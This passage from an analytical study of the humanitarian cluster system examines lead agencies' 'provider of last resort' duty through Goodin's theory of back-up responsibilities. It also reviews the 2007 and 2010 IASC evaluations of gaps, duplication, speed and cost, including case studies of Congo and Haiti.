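Goodin's lifeguard therefore resembles a cluster lead only in part. Appointing a lifeguard settles who rescues the swimmer, whereas a cluster lead must make sure that someone does the work and still has to arrange who does it in every emergency, often place by place. In the example of the two camps, naming a lead does not send either agency to camp B, but it gives both agencies someone whose suggestion each can expect the other to follow. That may not be enough if they also care about their donors' wishes or their own visibility.

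It is also harder to tell when a cluster lead has failed than when a lifeguard has sat in her chair while someone drowned. If a village has no water, the lead may have overlooked it, or may have asked six organizations that all said no.

Goodin writes mainly about the state and its citizens, which is a closer comparison. A state can be responsible for its citizens' health without employing the doctors. A cluster lead has a similar duty, but it cannot tax, license or prosecute as a state can.

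### Setting up a cluster

In the flooded district, the process starts with the Humanitarian Coordinator and the Humanitarian Country Team, which the Coordinator chairs and which includes the heads of UN agencies and NGOs working in the country. They decide which sectors need a cluster. Since 2012 the IASC has had four criteria:

- A new emergency, or a sharp turn for the worse in an existing one, has left gaps in coordination.
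- National organizations cannot meet the needs or coordinate the response.
- The needs span several sectors, and the existing arrangements can no longer deal with them.
- So many organizations are at work that a sector needs its own coordination.

The Coordinator then chooses a lead for each cluster in consultation with the team, considering which agencies can coordinate and respond, where they already work, and how quickly they could expand. The Coordinator sends the proposal and the reasons for it to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who passes it to the heads of the IASC organizations and the global leads for approval within 24 hours. In the largest emergencies, which the IASC then called Level 3, the team had 72 hours from the declaration to decide which clusters it needed. The "system-wide scale-up" procedure replaced Level 3 in 2018.

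For water, the Coordinator would normally propose UNICEF, the global lead. According to Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at national level*, national leadership matched the global arrangements in 95 per cent of operations in 2024. The global lead's national role is therefore close to a standing assignment, though the Coordinator can propose another agency where the usual one is badly placed to lead.

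Setting up clusters used to be easier. In early 2006 any IASC organization could ask for one, and the IASC wanted to eventually use clusters in every country with a Humanitarian Coordinator. By 2012 it had concluded that activation should be "more strategic, less automatic and time limited", because unnecessary clusters wasted resources and crowded out governments. Chaiban and Waaijman went further and proposed that Coordinators and their country teams decide which clusters to activate or merge.

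The lead is an agency, and the cluster coordinator runs the cluster day to day. If UNICEF leads the water cluster, for example, the head of its country office answers to the Humanitarian Coordinator for the cluster's work. According to OCHA guidance (2013), the heads of lead agencies represent both the cluster and their own agency on the country team, which can put them in an awkward position. In 2006 the IASC thought that full-time sector leads might be needed in some cases, particularly at the height of a crisis. UNHCR's emergency handbook now requires at least a dedicated coordinator and a dedicated information officer for each cluster UNHCR leads.

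A lead agency can share leadership of a cluster with an NGO or the government. The IASC encourages this, especially in remote areas where NGOs may be present and the UN may not, but the lead agency keeps its responsibilities. UNHCR advises against having two UN agencies lead a cluster together, since that dilutes accountability and complicates decisions.

### Finding and filling a gap

The coordinator first has to learn what people need and who is already helping them. Each organization reports what it is doing and where, and the cluster's information officer enters this in a single table called a 3W (who does what, where). The lead manages this information within its sector, and OCHA combines it across sectors.

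The cluster also needs to agree on what counts as enough. Suppose it plans for 15 litres of clean water per person per day. In the first week, the table for the flooded district might look like this:

| Area | People | Litres needed per day | Who delivers | Litres delivered per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20,000 | 300,000 | Two international NGOs | 400,000 |
| Roadside villages | 12,000 | 180,000 | National Red Cross society | 180,000 |
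| Far bank of the river | 8,000 | 120,000 | Nobody | 0 |
| Whole district | 40,000 | 600,000 | | 580,000 |

Across the district, deliveries come to 97 per cent of the need, yet one person in five has no clean water. The town has 100,000 litres a day more than it needs, enough to give everyone on the far bank 12.5 litres. If one of the NGOs can get its tanks across the river, this is a clear case of a gap next to duplication. A table of district totals alone would have hidden both.

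Once the table exists, the coordinator has to get organizations to fill the gaps. According to OCHA's paper of March 2006, country leads are responsible for securing commitments from the cluster's members to do this, and for following them up. The coordinator might ask one of the two NGOs in the town to supply the far bank. If it agrees, the cluster needs to record how much water the NGO will deliver and from what date, and someone has to check a few days later that the water is arriving. An unkept promise can be worse than none, because other organizations see from the table that the far bank is assigned and stay away.

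The NGO may also decline, perhaps because its donor is paying for work in the town or because it does not want to work under a UN agency. The lead cannot order it to go. Under the IASC's 2006 guidance, each organization decides how much to take part in a cluster, and is accountable to the lead only if it has specifically committed to being so.

In 2012 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) added minimum commitments for cluster members, such as participating consistently, sharing information about their resources, and working with others to use those resources well. But it described the commitments as "not prescriptive" and did not intend clusters to use them to exclude anyone. A cluster lead has no power to fine an NGO or to stop it from delivering water to a town that already has enough.

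UNICEF can try to persuade the NGO, ask other organizations, or take the problem to the Humanitarian Coordinator. It also has some influence over money, since the cluster helps set priorities for joint appeals and shared funds. The cluster coordinator can argue for putting the far bank ahead of extra supplies for the town, and can ask donors to pay for work there. This influence matters a good deal to an NGO that depends on those funds and very little to one with plenty of its own donations. If nobody agrees to go, UNICEF may have to supply the water itself as provider of last resort.

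### The core functions and the Transformative Agenda

In 2006 the IASC gave country leads 13 responsibilities, ranging from needs assessment to training. In the module of 2012, it listed six core functions for the cluster as a whole:

1. Support the delivery of aid, by giving organizations a place to agree on how to carry out the priorities and by eliminating duplication, such as the surplus water in the town.
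2. Inform the decisions of the Humanitarian Coordinator and the country team, by assessing needs, identifying gaps and deciding which matter most.
3. Plan the sector's work, including its objectives, standards and funding needs.
4. Speak up for the people affected and for the cluster's members, for example by asking the army to let water trucks over a bridge.
5. Monitor the strategy and its results, and recommend corrections.
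6. Prepare for the next emergency where the risk is high and the cluster has the capacity, for example by storing pumps before the next rainy season.

A cluster lead has to make members aware of the agreed technical standards and ensure that the response is in line with them, but it cannot impose them, just as it cannot order an organization to work in a particular place. Standards are still useful for dividing up work. If one organization thinks that 5 litres of water per person a day is enough and another thinks 15, the first will report a village as covered and the second will see a gap.

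The six functions are part of the Transformative Agenda, a set of reforms that the heads of the IASC organizations agreed on in December 2011 after finding shortcomings in the response to several major disasters in 2010 and 2011. They wanted to return clusters to their original purpose of finding gaps, planning and getting results. Large clusters had trouble making decisions, so the reforms encouraged clusters to have a small advisory group set the strategy and to use other meetings for exchanging information. In the larger emergencies, the advisory group would have at most 15 members. The reforms also included the minimum commitments for members and tighter rules for activation.

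The IASC also introduced regular checks on clusters. The coordinator fills in a checklist two weeks, one month and two months after activation. A fuller performance report follows after three months and then every six months, based on questionnaires for the coordinator and members. Their answers can reveal that meetings are useless or that nobody has seen the plan. But these answers are opinions of the cluster, and people it has not reached do not fill in a questionnaire, so a cluster could score well while missing them.

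The 2012 module is ambiguous about who is responsible for running a cluster well. The IASC called a well-run cluster a formal deliverable of the lead agency, but it also described the efficient running of clusters as the joint responsibility of the lead, the coordinator, the donors and all the members. Sharing responsibility is realistic, because a lead can achieve little if members do not take part or donors do not pay. But it also gives the lead an easy excuse when something goes wrong, and it closely resembles the "collaborative approach" that had failed in Darfur.

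Chaiban and Waaijman kept the six functions in 2025 when they proposed cutting the number of clusters from eleven to eight.

### To whom the lead answers

A lead agency is accountable at two levels. Its headquarters is accountable to the ERC for the sector's preparedness worldwide, including training, standby staff, stockpiles and standards. Its country office is accountable to the Humanitarian Coordinator, who in turn answers to the ERC. UNICEF's headquarters would be responsible if there were no trained coordinators or spare pumps when the river flooded, while its country office would be responsible for the missing water on the far bank. The global cluster can send advice and people, but the country cluster does not report to it.

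Goodin thinks resources should accompany a responsibility, but the IASC made special provision for them only at the start. It launched an appeal for $39 million in March 2006 to build global capacity and planned another for 2007. After that, the agencies were to cover the costs of global leadership through their normal fundraising.

The country office is also only partly accountable to the Humanitarian Coordinator, because it still reports to its own agency on the agency's activities. Chaiban and Waaijman proposed that the cluster coordinators in a country work in one place and report to the Humanitarian Coordinator by a "dotted line", a secondary reporting line alongside the one to their employer. They saw a risk that Humanitarian Coordinators would give the cluster coordinators tasks that the country team had not agreed to, or would be too stretched to manage them.

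Suppose UNICEF, as lead of the water cluster, called no meetings and one area went without water for a month. Under the 2006 guidance, the Humanitarian Coordinator would first consult UNICEF and, if necessary, the country team, and could then propose another arrangement, such as a different lead. Before doing so, the Humanitarian Coordinator could also ask the Emergency Relief Coordinator (ERC) to consult the heads of the Inter-Agency Standing Committee organizations. UNHCR describes a similar procedure today, in which the Humanitarian Coordinator reports the problem to the ERC, who may raise it with those heads. Under either procedure, the most serious penalty is losing the lead role. Neither the Humanitarian Coordinator nor the ERC can cut UNICEF's budget or dismiss its staff.

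The IFRC accepted even less responsibility. When it took on shelter after natural disasters, it agreed with OCHA to be a "convener" rather than a lead. It promised to do its utmost within its means, but refused to be provider of last resort or to be accountable to any part of the UN system. So if the flood had also destroyed houses, the IFRC would have coordinated shelter without answering to the Humanitarian Coordinator. The IASC presumably accepted these terms because the IFRC was capable and the alternative was to leave the sector without anyone, as it had in September 2005.

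### Closing a cluster

Clusters are meant to be temporary. Under the 2012 rules, the country team reviews every six months whether each one is still needed, and in the largest emergencies the first review comes within three months. A cluster can close when needs have fallen sharply or when national bodies can take over. The Humanitarian Coordinator sends the ERC a recommendation to close it, which the heads of the IASC organizations must approve.

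Clusters can close at different times. In the flooded district, the water cluster might hand its records and plans to the local water office once the wells were clean, while a shelter cluster continued. The IASC warned against closing a cluster too early where a new disaster was likely, because setting it up again costs money and the country loses the chance to prepare.

Clusters seem to close too late more often than too early. In 2012 the IASC advised clusters to draw up a handover plan soon after they started. In 2025 Chaiban and Waaijman found that handovers were still often late, which they attributed to weak enforcement and misaligned incentives. They also found that national and local bodies were struggling for funds. They recommended that country teams and lead agencies plan the handover with the authorities from the outset and estimate its cost. They also wanted lead agencies and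 Humanitarian Coordinators to be judged partly on progress towards handover.

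## Who must act when no one else does

In the flooded district, UNICEF can ask every organization in the water cluster to supply the far bank of the river, and all of them can decline without breaking a rule, leaving 8,000 people without clean water. For this situation, the IASC made the lead agency the "provider of last resort", which must fill the gap itself or get someone else to do it. Because this duty applies only after everything else has failed, its effect depends largely on when the lead agency is excused from it.

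### How the promise acquired conditions

In September 2005 the heads of the IASC organizations wrote that a lead "will act as the provider of last resort", with no conditions in that sentence. The IASC's working group accepted the principle but soon asked for clarification of what it would mean financially for the leads.

IASC members also doubted that the idea suited every cluster. A water lead can truck in water, but camp management and early recovery involve many sectors at once. In December 2005 one of the heads said it was hard even to identify the agency responsible for protection. The IASC recorded a suggestion that the Humanitarian Coordinator, and eventually the ERC, should decide when agencies could not agree. The "collaborative approach" that had failed in Darfur had a similar procedure.

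In November 2006 the IASC called the provider of last resort critical to the cluster approach, because "without it the element of predictability is lost". But it also narrowed the commitment, so that a lead had only to do its utmost, and only if it had unimpeded access, security and available funding. The IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of ‘Provider of Last Resort’*, of June 2008, reaffirmed this wording with some clarifications.

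To cover the far bank, UNICEF first calls on all the relevant organizations. If none will go, UNICEF "may need to commit itself to filling the gap", depending on how urgent the need is. If donors don't fund the work, UNICEF isn't expected to do it, but must keep trying to raise the money with the Humanitarian Coordinator and donors. If the army has closed the bridge, or fighting makes the crossing too dangerous, UNICEF must keep pressing for a solution and explain to the others involved what is stopping the work. A closed bridge excuses UNICEF only once it, the country team and the Humanitarian Coordinator have all tried and failed to get access.

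In 2008 the IASC put the duty a little more firmly, saying that where conditions allow, a lead "must be ready to ensure the provision of services" that fill critical gaps. A lead can meet this duty by paying an NGO to do the work. Under the same guidance, if a camp has no latrines, the provider of last resort is the water and sanitation lead, not the camp management lead. In protection, each specialized agency is responsible for its own area, such as UNICEF for children and the UN Mine Action Service for mines. Two organizations that lead a country's cluster together have to define which of them would act as last resort for what. The government of the affected country still has the primary responsibility, so the lead comes after both the government and the cluster's members.

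### Goodin on agents who default

Appointing someone to a task can make everyone else less likely to do it. Goodin cites the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. On the account he accepts, onlookers did nothing because they thought stopping murders was a job for the police. Bathers might likewise stand and watch while a lifeguard bungles a rescue. Goodin concludes that back-up responsibilities are important because they specify who must act when the agent first assigned a task does not do it.

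For Goodin, back-up duties apply whatever the reason for the default. If a lifeguard fails to save a drowning swimmer, the others on the beach have a duty to help, whether she is drunk or has broken her leg. The reason matters when people judge the lifeguard. The IASC's three conditions concern only whether the lead agency has an excuse. An agency that cannot raise money for the far bank may be blameless, but the people there still have a claim on anyone else who could help.

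Goodin makes a similar point about people who never had a protector. In his example, a hospital admits an acutely ill patient but, through a clerical error, leaves the patient off every doctor's list. The patient becomes the "residual responsibility" of all the hospital's doctors. Likewise, all states together are responsible for refugees whom no state protects. No particular state has a duty to take them in, but every state does wrong if it presses its own citizens' claims strongly at the refugees' expense.

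In a cluster, the members act first and the lead is their back-up, whereas on Goodin's beach the lifeguard acts first and the bathers are the back-up. The IASC named no particular organization as back-up for the lead, so if UNICEF fails to act, the far bank is again the responsibility of everyone in general. That residual responsibility gives the people there a claim, but it does not settle who should go. Ten doctors who all know about the unlisted patient may each leave him to the other nine, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

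Goodin also thinks those who benefit from a division of responsibilities must make sure it covers everyone. If all the bathers want to swim without rescuing anyone, they have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. A lawyer may press a client's case as hard as possible only if everyone has a lawyer. In relief work, this would mean that an NGO may concentrate on its chosen town only if it also helps ensure that someone looks after the other places. The IASC puts most of this burden on the lead, whereas Goodin would spread it over all the organizations that want to keep choosing their own projects.

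In his last footnote, Goodin considers whether back-up duties oblige well-off Swedes, who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't, to send all their food to starving people in Africa whom nobody else will feed. He answers that one of the more important back-up duties is to organize political action, so that the community as a whole does what is needed and individuals do not have to do it all themselves. An aid agency has a similar duty to lobby donors when it cannot pay for the work itself.

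### Three hard cases

Suppose UNICEF has money in the country but has planned to spend it on schools. The IASC excuses a lead agency from acting if "funds are not forthcoming for these activities", which could mean that no donor has paid for water on the far bank or that UNICEF has no money it could move there. The second reading fits the phrase "last resort" better, because an agency that works only when donors pay for the particular job acts like any other contractor.

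How much a lead agency can provide depends on financial arrangements it made long before the emergency. Steets, Grünewald and colleagues found in their *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (2010) that UNICEF could draw on emergency budget lines, borrow from its regular programmes or release emergency stocks. WFP had an "immediate response account" that could pay start-up costs for the food, logistics and telecommunications clusters. An agency without such reserves could make the same commitments but be unable to meet them.

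A lead that has money should not always spend it on the gap. On Goodin's account, the lead's special duty is a way of carrying out the general duty to help people, so UNICEF would be right to leave the money where it is if it does more good there. But UNICEF should then say so, and the people on the far bank would still need help from someone else. If UNICEF is really keeping the money in schools because that is its usual work, it has defaulted, and by Goodin's standard the duty passes to the others.

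If no organization has the money, however, the unmet need is not strictly a gap, because none could have met it, and naming a provider of last resort does not change that. Goodin would say that the community has given the lead a responsibility without the resources for it, and should either correct this or help the lead. His argument implies that donor governments should help, since they could pay. The IASC told leads to keep appealing to donors, but its guidance gives donors no back-up duty. Steets and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect leads to cover major gaps caused by a shortage of resources.

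The third possibility is that the lead itself causes the gap. For example, an NGO may be ready to cross the river but have to wait weeks for UNICEF to release a grant. Stoddard and colleagues described lead agencies' procurement and funding procedures as painfully slow, and reported that the delays had caused a great deal of friction with partners outside the UN.

A cluster can also narrow its lead's duty by deciding which needs count. After the Pakistan earthquake of October 2005, the camp management cluster agreed on a strategy, endorsed by the government, that covered only sites with at least 50 tents and road access. This left out people in smaller or more remote settlements. Under the 2008 guidance, the lead has to fill critical gaps "identified by the cluster", so the duty would not apply to needs that the cluster has decided not to count or never discusses. Steets and colleagues found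 clusters that met irregularly or never, including early recovery in Uganda and nutrition in Haiti.

In these cases, the cluster system makes the Humanitarian Coordinator responsible for noticing the gap and acting on it. Stoddard and colleagues found no example of a lead losing its role because of poor performance. The Coordinators in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda preferred to consult a weak lead rather than punish it, and thought that removing one should be a last resort. Three years later, Steets and colleagues judged that leads were minimally accountable to the Coordinator in every country they studied except the Democratic Republic of Congo. They did find some pressure from cluster members, who in Haiti, for example, demanded more commitment from their leads.

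### What a conditional promise is worth

One objection is that a promise to act if funds are available commits the lead to very little. Where there is money and access, some organization will probably do the work anyway. Where either is missing, the lead has an excuse, and these are often the crises in which people most need a last resort. Funding is also a stranger condition than access or security because it depends partly on the lead's own efforts, so an agency that does little to raise money for its sector can truthfully report that it has none.

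Sometimes no organization takes on work that is possible. Before 2005, most organizations stayed out of camp management for reasons that had little to do with money. If a camp is safe to reach, donors will pay, and everyone still declines, all three conditions hold and the lead has no excuse for not acting. This is a failure to allocate the work, which the lead can fix by taking on the camp itself.

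Even when a condition fails, the lead has to look for gaps, ask others to fill them, and report the ones that remain. The earlier model of ten agencies and one task shows why reporting matters. With no agency assigned, all ten stay away in 7.7 per cent of cases. If they assign the task to a lead that fails to act one time in ten, and the other nine stay away because they believe the lead will do it, nobody goes in 10 per cent of cases. Gaps are then more common than with no assignment, although the agencies send far fewer duplicate teams.

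If the lead instead reports at once that it can't go, the other nine can decide again whether to go. Without a new assignment, they all stay away in 7.5 per cent of those cases. Since the lead can't go in 10 per cent of cases, the task goes undone in only 0.75 per cent of all cases. This assumes that whatever stopped the lead does not stop the others. If the army has closed the only bridge, nobody can cross that day even if the lead reports the problem, though the report may help the Humanitarian Coordinator put pressure on the army.

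A critic can answer that the IASC could have required leads to look, ask and report without calling them providers. It had already made country leads responsible for identifying gaps and securing commitments to fill them. Leads also have a reason not to publicize their own failures. On balance, the duty does require something of leads, but much less than the name "provider of last resort" suggests.

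### What the leads actually did

Two evaluations for the IASC, in 2007 and 2010, looked at whether leads acted on the duty. In the first, Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which a lead had acted as provider of last resort, or in which a country team had called on one to do so. Yet many local gaps remained in each of the four countries they studied most closely, and in Somalia the gaps were huge. The leads had not arranged for anyone to fill them and were not using their own budgets to do so. They mostly pressed donors for more money and urged other organizations to step in, with mixed success. A few cluster coordinators said their agencies did not have the power to fill the larger gaps.

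In a September 2006 letter, NGOs working in Somalia complained that the UN was passing its last-resort responsibilities on to them in a difficult environment, without paying the start-up costs of new operations or giving local NGOs long-term support. If they were right, organizations with less money than the cluster leads were carrying the risk that the IASC had meant the leads to carry.

Leads did accept the less demanding responsibility of responding to gaps by finding partners, which is the step before acting as provider of last resort. When UNICEF recognized gaps in its water coverage during droughts in Somalia, it recruited more local NGOs. UNHCR had no presence in the south and centre of the country before it took on the protection cluster, and afterwards it built a network of more than 30 national partners there.

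Part of the problem was that cluster leads and Humanitarian Coordinators did not agree on when the duty applied. No one had set a threshold for the severity of a need or the number of people affected, or a procedure for invoking the duty. Stoddard and colleagues advised the IASC to consider setting such criteria and finding a way to pay for the response. One suggestion they had received was a special fund, held within an agency or linked to an existing pool such as the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. The guidance that the IASC endorsed in June 2008 contains no thresholds and no fund.

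By 2010, most lead agencies had accepted the work of coordination and were providing resources for coordinators. But Steets and colleagues found that these agencies rarely used their own resources to fill critical gaps. Only 26 per cent of their survey respondents had experienced a situation in which a lead acted as provider of last resort. Several respondents may have had the same event in mind, so the figure does not show the share of emergencies in which this happened. It suggests that leads had begun to act on the duty at least occasionally. Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda were in both evaluations, but the 2007 finding came from interviews, so the two results are not directly comparable.

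A last resort should be rare, but Steets and colleagues did not read the low figure as a sign that cluster members were filling the gaps themselves. They found that most leads responded to critical gaps by appealing to donors, which made them "advocates of last resort". They also noted that this followed the IASC's guidance, so a lead that sent out an appeal and waited could say that it had done its duty.

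## Whether gaps and duplication fell

Leads rarely paid to fill gaps themselves, but clusters could still have reduced gaps and duplication by getting other organizations to spread out. The main evidence on this comes from the two evaluations the IASC commissioned of its own reform. Stoddard and colleagues reviewed the first two years and judged in 2007 that the benefits exceeded the costs. After five years, Steets and colleagues judged that the benefits "slightly outweigh" the costs. Neither team had a count of gaps or duplicate projects from before and after the clusters began, so both relied mostly on what aid workers told them.

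### How the two teams worked

Stoddard and colleagues consulted more than 400 people, and another 334 filled in an online survey. They visited Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, and studied Somalia from Nairobi. They also reviewed six sudden emergencies remotely: the 2005 earthquake and 2007 floods in Pakistan, the 2006 earthquake at Yogyakarta in Indonesia, the 2006 war in Lebanon, the December 2006 typhoons in the Philippines, and the early 2007 floods in Mozambique. They asked whether coordination had improved and assumed that better coordination would help people in need. They did not interview anyone who received aid.

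Many of the aid workers the evaluators met in the field were too new to compare the clusters with what came before, so the evaluators gave more weight to those who had been there longer. In Congo, they visited the capital and the province of South Kivu, where most people thought the system worked well, but dropped a planned visit to Katanga. They had assumed that travel inside Somalia was impossible and learned in Nairobi that it wasn't, so they used telephone interviews to make up for the missed trip.

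The choice of informants also matters, because the team concentrated on the agencies that led clusters, and informants from outside the UN were much less positive than UN staff. Even the harshest critics, though, saw some benefits and did not want to go back to the earlier arrangements.

Steets and colleagues used a stronger design. Eight evaluators visited Haiti, Myanmar, Chad, the occupied Palestinian territory, Uganda and Congo between September and December 2009. They interviewed aid workers, sat in on cluster meetings, ran a survey and held group discussions with affected people in every country. They also rated each cluster on the same 19 indicators. The ratings only ranked performance from worse to better, so the team could not average them across countries and instead reported patterns it saw in all six.

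An inter-agency committee chose the six countries, and all of them had clusters. Both evaluations predate the reforms of 2011 and 2012, which were meant to fix some of the faults the evaluations describe.

### Gaps

In the 2007 survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that organizations filled gaps better where there were clusters than where there were none. Stoddard and colleagues described how clusters might have helped. Many began by mapping who was working where, and some compared this map with a map of needs to find neglected areas. Cluster leads then steered newly arrived organizations towards those areas. Some participants also described peer pressure to find and fill gaps.

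A few lead agencies also expanded their work. In northern Uganda, UNHCR had worked only with refugees, then took on protection and camp management for people displaced inside the country. There were complaints there that it started late, but UNHCR and its partners both said its presence would have been much smaller without the clusters. UNICEF made water and sanitation in emergencies a higher priority, and coverage rose.

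Still, most of the gaps that clusters closed were small, within a single sector and in particular areas. The results were weaker in sudden disasters. Clusters in the Pakistan earthquake had no written guidance, and people there did not understand well what filling gaps should involve. The response in the Philippines went better, with an agency covering every part of it at both national and provincial level. In several sudden disasters, country teams activated as many as 11 clusters, some for sectors that had no gap, which may have drawn money and staff away from sectors that did.

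Three years later, Steets and colleagues found clear growth in work that had previously received little or no attention, especially on gender-based violence, child protection and, in the Palestinian territory, disability. But they judged the overall effect on coverage to be limited. Affected people in Myanmar, the Palestinian territory, Uganda and Congo had not noticed any marked change in the amount or quality of aid when clusters were introduced.

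This doesn't flatly contradict the 2007 survey, because the aid workers were comparing ways of coordinating, while the people in the group discussions were comparing the aid they got. Someone in a camp might well not notice a modest improvement, particularly if the crisis was getting worse. It is less likely that clusters closed large gaps without anyone affected noticing.

The effect was limited partly because many clusters did not explicitly aim to organize a response to priority gaps. The food security and farming cluster in Uganda was an exception, drawing up a detailed plan of activities in an order of priority set by the communities.

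### Duplication

The evidence on duplication is more concrete. In northern Uganda, the protection cluster found organizations running the same programmes in the same region, and one of them agreed to move its programme to an area without one. Steets and colleagues reported that most of the aid workers they interviewed could name a duplicate project that a cluster had helped to avoid. Typically, two organizations had discovered at a meeting, or from the table of who does what and where, that they were planning similar projects for the same area.

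Results were clearest where a cluster had built a tool to reduce gaps and duplication. Shelter clusters in Haiti and the Palestinian territory kept databases of who had received help, and Uganda's education cluster kept one for schools. These databases also exposed people claiming the same support several times and teachers who weren't turning up. In Congo, the food security cluster listed projects while they were still being planned, so that organizations could change their plans before spending the money.

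Nobody knows what share of all duplication these examples represent. A cluster can only spot overlaps among organizations that report to it, and in most of the places studied, few local NGOs and no private companies took part. A better database would also find more duplicates even if the true number were falling, so the number found would be a poor measure of success.

Needs assessments remained an obvious case of duplication. People in Myanmar and Uganda told the evaluators that one organization after another had asked them the same or very similar questions. Clusters circulated the results of assessments but did little to reduce their number. Steets and colleagues pointed out that each organization has a strong incentive to do its own assessment, because it helps the organization raise funds and gives it a way into a new area.

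Clusters also duplicated some existing coordination. All six countries already had sector groups of some kind. In Congo the clusters replaced these groups and did better, but in Chad the two ran side by side with little contact. Aid workers in all six complained of too many meetings.

### Speed

Neither evaluation shows whether aid arrived sooner because of clusters. Stoddard and colleagues had no baseline for the six sudden emergencies, and their findings were uneven. After the Yogyakarta earthquake, agencies set up clusters and sent staff within 72 hours, which many considered a great improvement on the response in Aceh less than two years before. But Aceh is a poor comparison because the tsunami had struck several countries at once. In Lebanon, a shelter coordinator did not reach the field until three weeks after the ceasefire.

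Other causes often mattered more than clusters. The Mozambique response was fast mainly because the government had prepared well, although extra staff sent through the clusters helped. The evaluators attributed the long delays after the 2007 Pakistan floods to the government's approach, difficulties with access and a poor response to the funding appeal, problems the clusters could not overcome.

Steets and colleagues thought clusters both helped and hindered humanitarian work. When everyone knows in advance who leads a sector, its organizations can start to meet sooner, but the meetings can then cause delays. In Chad, decision-making was so centralized that it delayed the local response, and in Congo, full-time coordinators in the capital, far from the work, tended to add layers of bureaucracy.

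The longest delays that either team described were in funding. Stoddard and colleagues heard of several cases in which emergency funds took six months or more to pass from a UN agency to the NGO doing the work. A standing lead might save a few days of negotiation at the start of an emergency, but that helps an NGO little if it then waits six months for the money.

### Cost

Donors gave more than $57 million through the two global cluster appeals, which covered April 2006 to March 2008. That was about 0.74 per cent of all humanitarian aid in 2006 and 2007. Coordination within countries cost extra, including $4.6 million in the Palestinian territory in 2009 and about $470,000 requested by each Congo cluster in 2010. In both places the total was a little over 0.6 per cent of the aid received. These percentages leave out what lead agencies spent from their own budgets.

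Adding the two shares, which come from different years, gives about 1.4 per cent. If duplicate aid does no good at all, clusters would repay their cost by moving about 1.4 per cent of aid from duplicate projects to places that needed it. That is a small share, and in a small country avoiding a handful of duplicate projects might be enough.

People who regularly attended cluster meetings told Steets and colleagues that coordination took up around a quarter of their time. If an NGO has 20 professional staff and two of them attend regularly, it spends the equivalent of half a post on coordination, or 2.5 per cent of its professional time. Counting this time as lost output raises the share of aid that clusters would have to put to better use to break even to nearly 4 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because these organizations also attended sector meetings before clusters existed.

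The burden of meetings varied. Stoddard and colleagues noticed that the number of meetings usually peaked when clusters started, then levelled off as members merged or dropped subgroups. Uganda's clusters held all their meetings in the capital in one week of the month, leaving the other weeks free for field travel. Somalia was the worst case, with nine different meetings for health alone.

Nobody has measured how much aid the clusters redirected, so the verdict that benefits slightly outweighed costs rests on judgement. Steets and colleagues added, in the clusters' favour, that donors and agencies pay for coordination, but the people affected by a crisis suffer when it is missing.

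### The Democratic Republic of Congo

Of the six countries in the 2010 evaluation, Congo offers the strongest case for the clusters. *Democratic Republic of Congo* (Binder, de Geoffroy and Sokpoh, 2010) describes a country with decades of violence, an estimated 2.1 million internally displaced people, severe hunger, and many places that aid workers could hardly reach. Its country team began using clusters in 2006, along with several other reforms. Fieldwork took place in November and December 2009.

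Coverage had clearly increased in protection, water and sanitation, education, nutrition and logistics. Stocks were also better placed, and by 2007 the water cluster had organized five regional depots whose supplies any agency in the sector could use. The nutrition cluster set up a group to check whether survey data were credible before anyone acted on them.

Unlike most of the other countries, Congo also had a strong Humanitarian Coordinator who used the clusters. OCHA assessed each cluster twice a year and passed on the results, so the Coordinator knew which leads were neglecting their role and could press them. The clusters made formal recommendations and followed them up in meetings with each other.

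A large fund pooled from several donors gave the clusters real influence. At first, cluster members helped decide which projects received money. This let them fund the plans they had made together, but it also led organizations to back one another's proposals, and some weaker projects won funding. The rules later changed so that clusters set priorities and criteria but no longer chose the projects. Binder and colleagues still found many problems after the change, and the fund continued to take up a lot of meeting time.

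Binder and colleagues also found that decision-making power and money for coordination remained too concentrated in the capital, Kinshasa, and that some provinces got no useful support from there. In South Kivu, which had made a good impression in 2007, the food security cluster was meeting irregularly or not at all by late 2009. They recommended moving most coordination resources to the provinces and giving coordinators other work as well, except during sudden crises.

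It is hard to say how much the clusters contributed to these results, because the Coordinator, the fund and a capable OCHA office each made the clusters work better and also used them in their own work. A country that copied only the clusters could not expect the same results.

### Haiti before the earthquake

Steets and colleagues published their findings on Haiti in April 2010, three months after the earthquake of 12 January, but they did the fieldwork in October and November 2009. The study covers the response to hurricane damage and to a crisis that had already lasted for years, and it describes the clusters that existed when the earthquake struck. The team chose not to ask aid workers in Haiti to comment on the draft while they were dealing with the disaster, so this study was checked less than the other five.

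Some clusters had made practical progress. Besides the shelter database, members had agreed on common pay rates for relief work and a standard package of household goods. Common pay rates matter because organizations paying different wages in neighbouring villages can draw workers away from each other's projects. The education cluster also won praise for spreading the relevant standards. After the main relief period, clusters reviewed their strengths and weaknesses.

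Other clusters barely functioned. The agriculture and nutrition clusters met irregularly or not at all, and having separate clusters for food aid and agriculture caused serious problems. The water cluster met at the same time as the national water meetings, so officials could not attend both.

Aid could also be badly designed without being duplicated. Food distributions put women in acute danger, despite WFP's preparations, and camps lacked separate toilets for men and women. The clusters dealt with such problems only after they arose. A database that stops a family from receiving two shelters does not prevent them, which is one reason a fall in duplication is weak evidence that people were better served.

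### Why the effect of the clusters is hard to isolate

A good test would compare similar emergencies with and without clusters. Steets and colleagues tried to compare regions within countries, but those without active clusters differed too much from the others. They also tried to follow long crises over time, but security, funding, weather and the movements of displaced people changed along with the clusters, and information about the years before the clusters was hard to get.

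Increased funding is the most serious rival explanation. Stoddard and colleagues found that funding for Congo, Uganda and Somalia rose by 56 per cent between 2005 and 2006, when the clusters began, and that the number of organizations receiving funds rose by 32 per cent. The evaluators thought that political events and greater public attention probably explained the increase better than the clusters did. An aid worker who said in 2007 that organizations were filling more gaps could therefore have been right even if the clusters had contributed nothing.

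The growth in the number of organizations may also have hidden some of the clusters' success. Fifty organizations make 1,225 pairs that might overlap, while 66, a third more, make 2,145 pairs, or 75 per cent more. If duplication stayed level while so many newcomers arrived, coordination had probably improved, but a count of duplicates would not show it. The rise in funding, by contrast, makes the clusters look better on gaps.

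Despite these doubts, the evidence supports the fairly modest claims that clusters helped organizations find and avoid some duplicate projects and that several lead agencies expanded into work they had not done before. The evidence that clusters reduced total unmet need is much weaker.

### Shared information or an assigned lead

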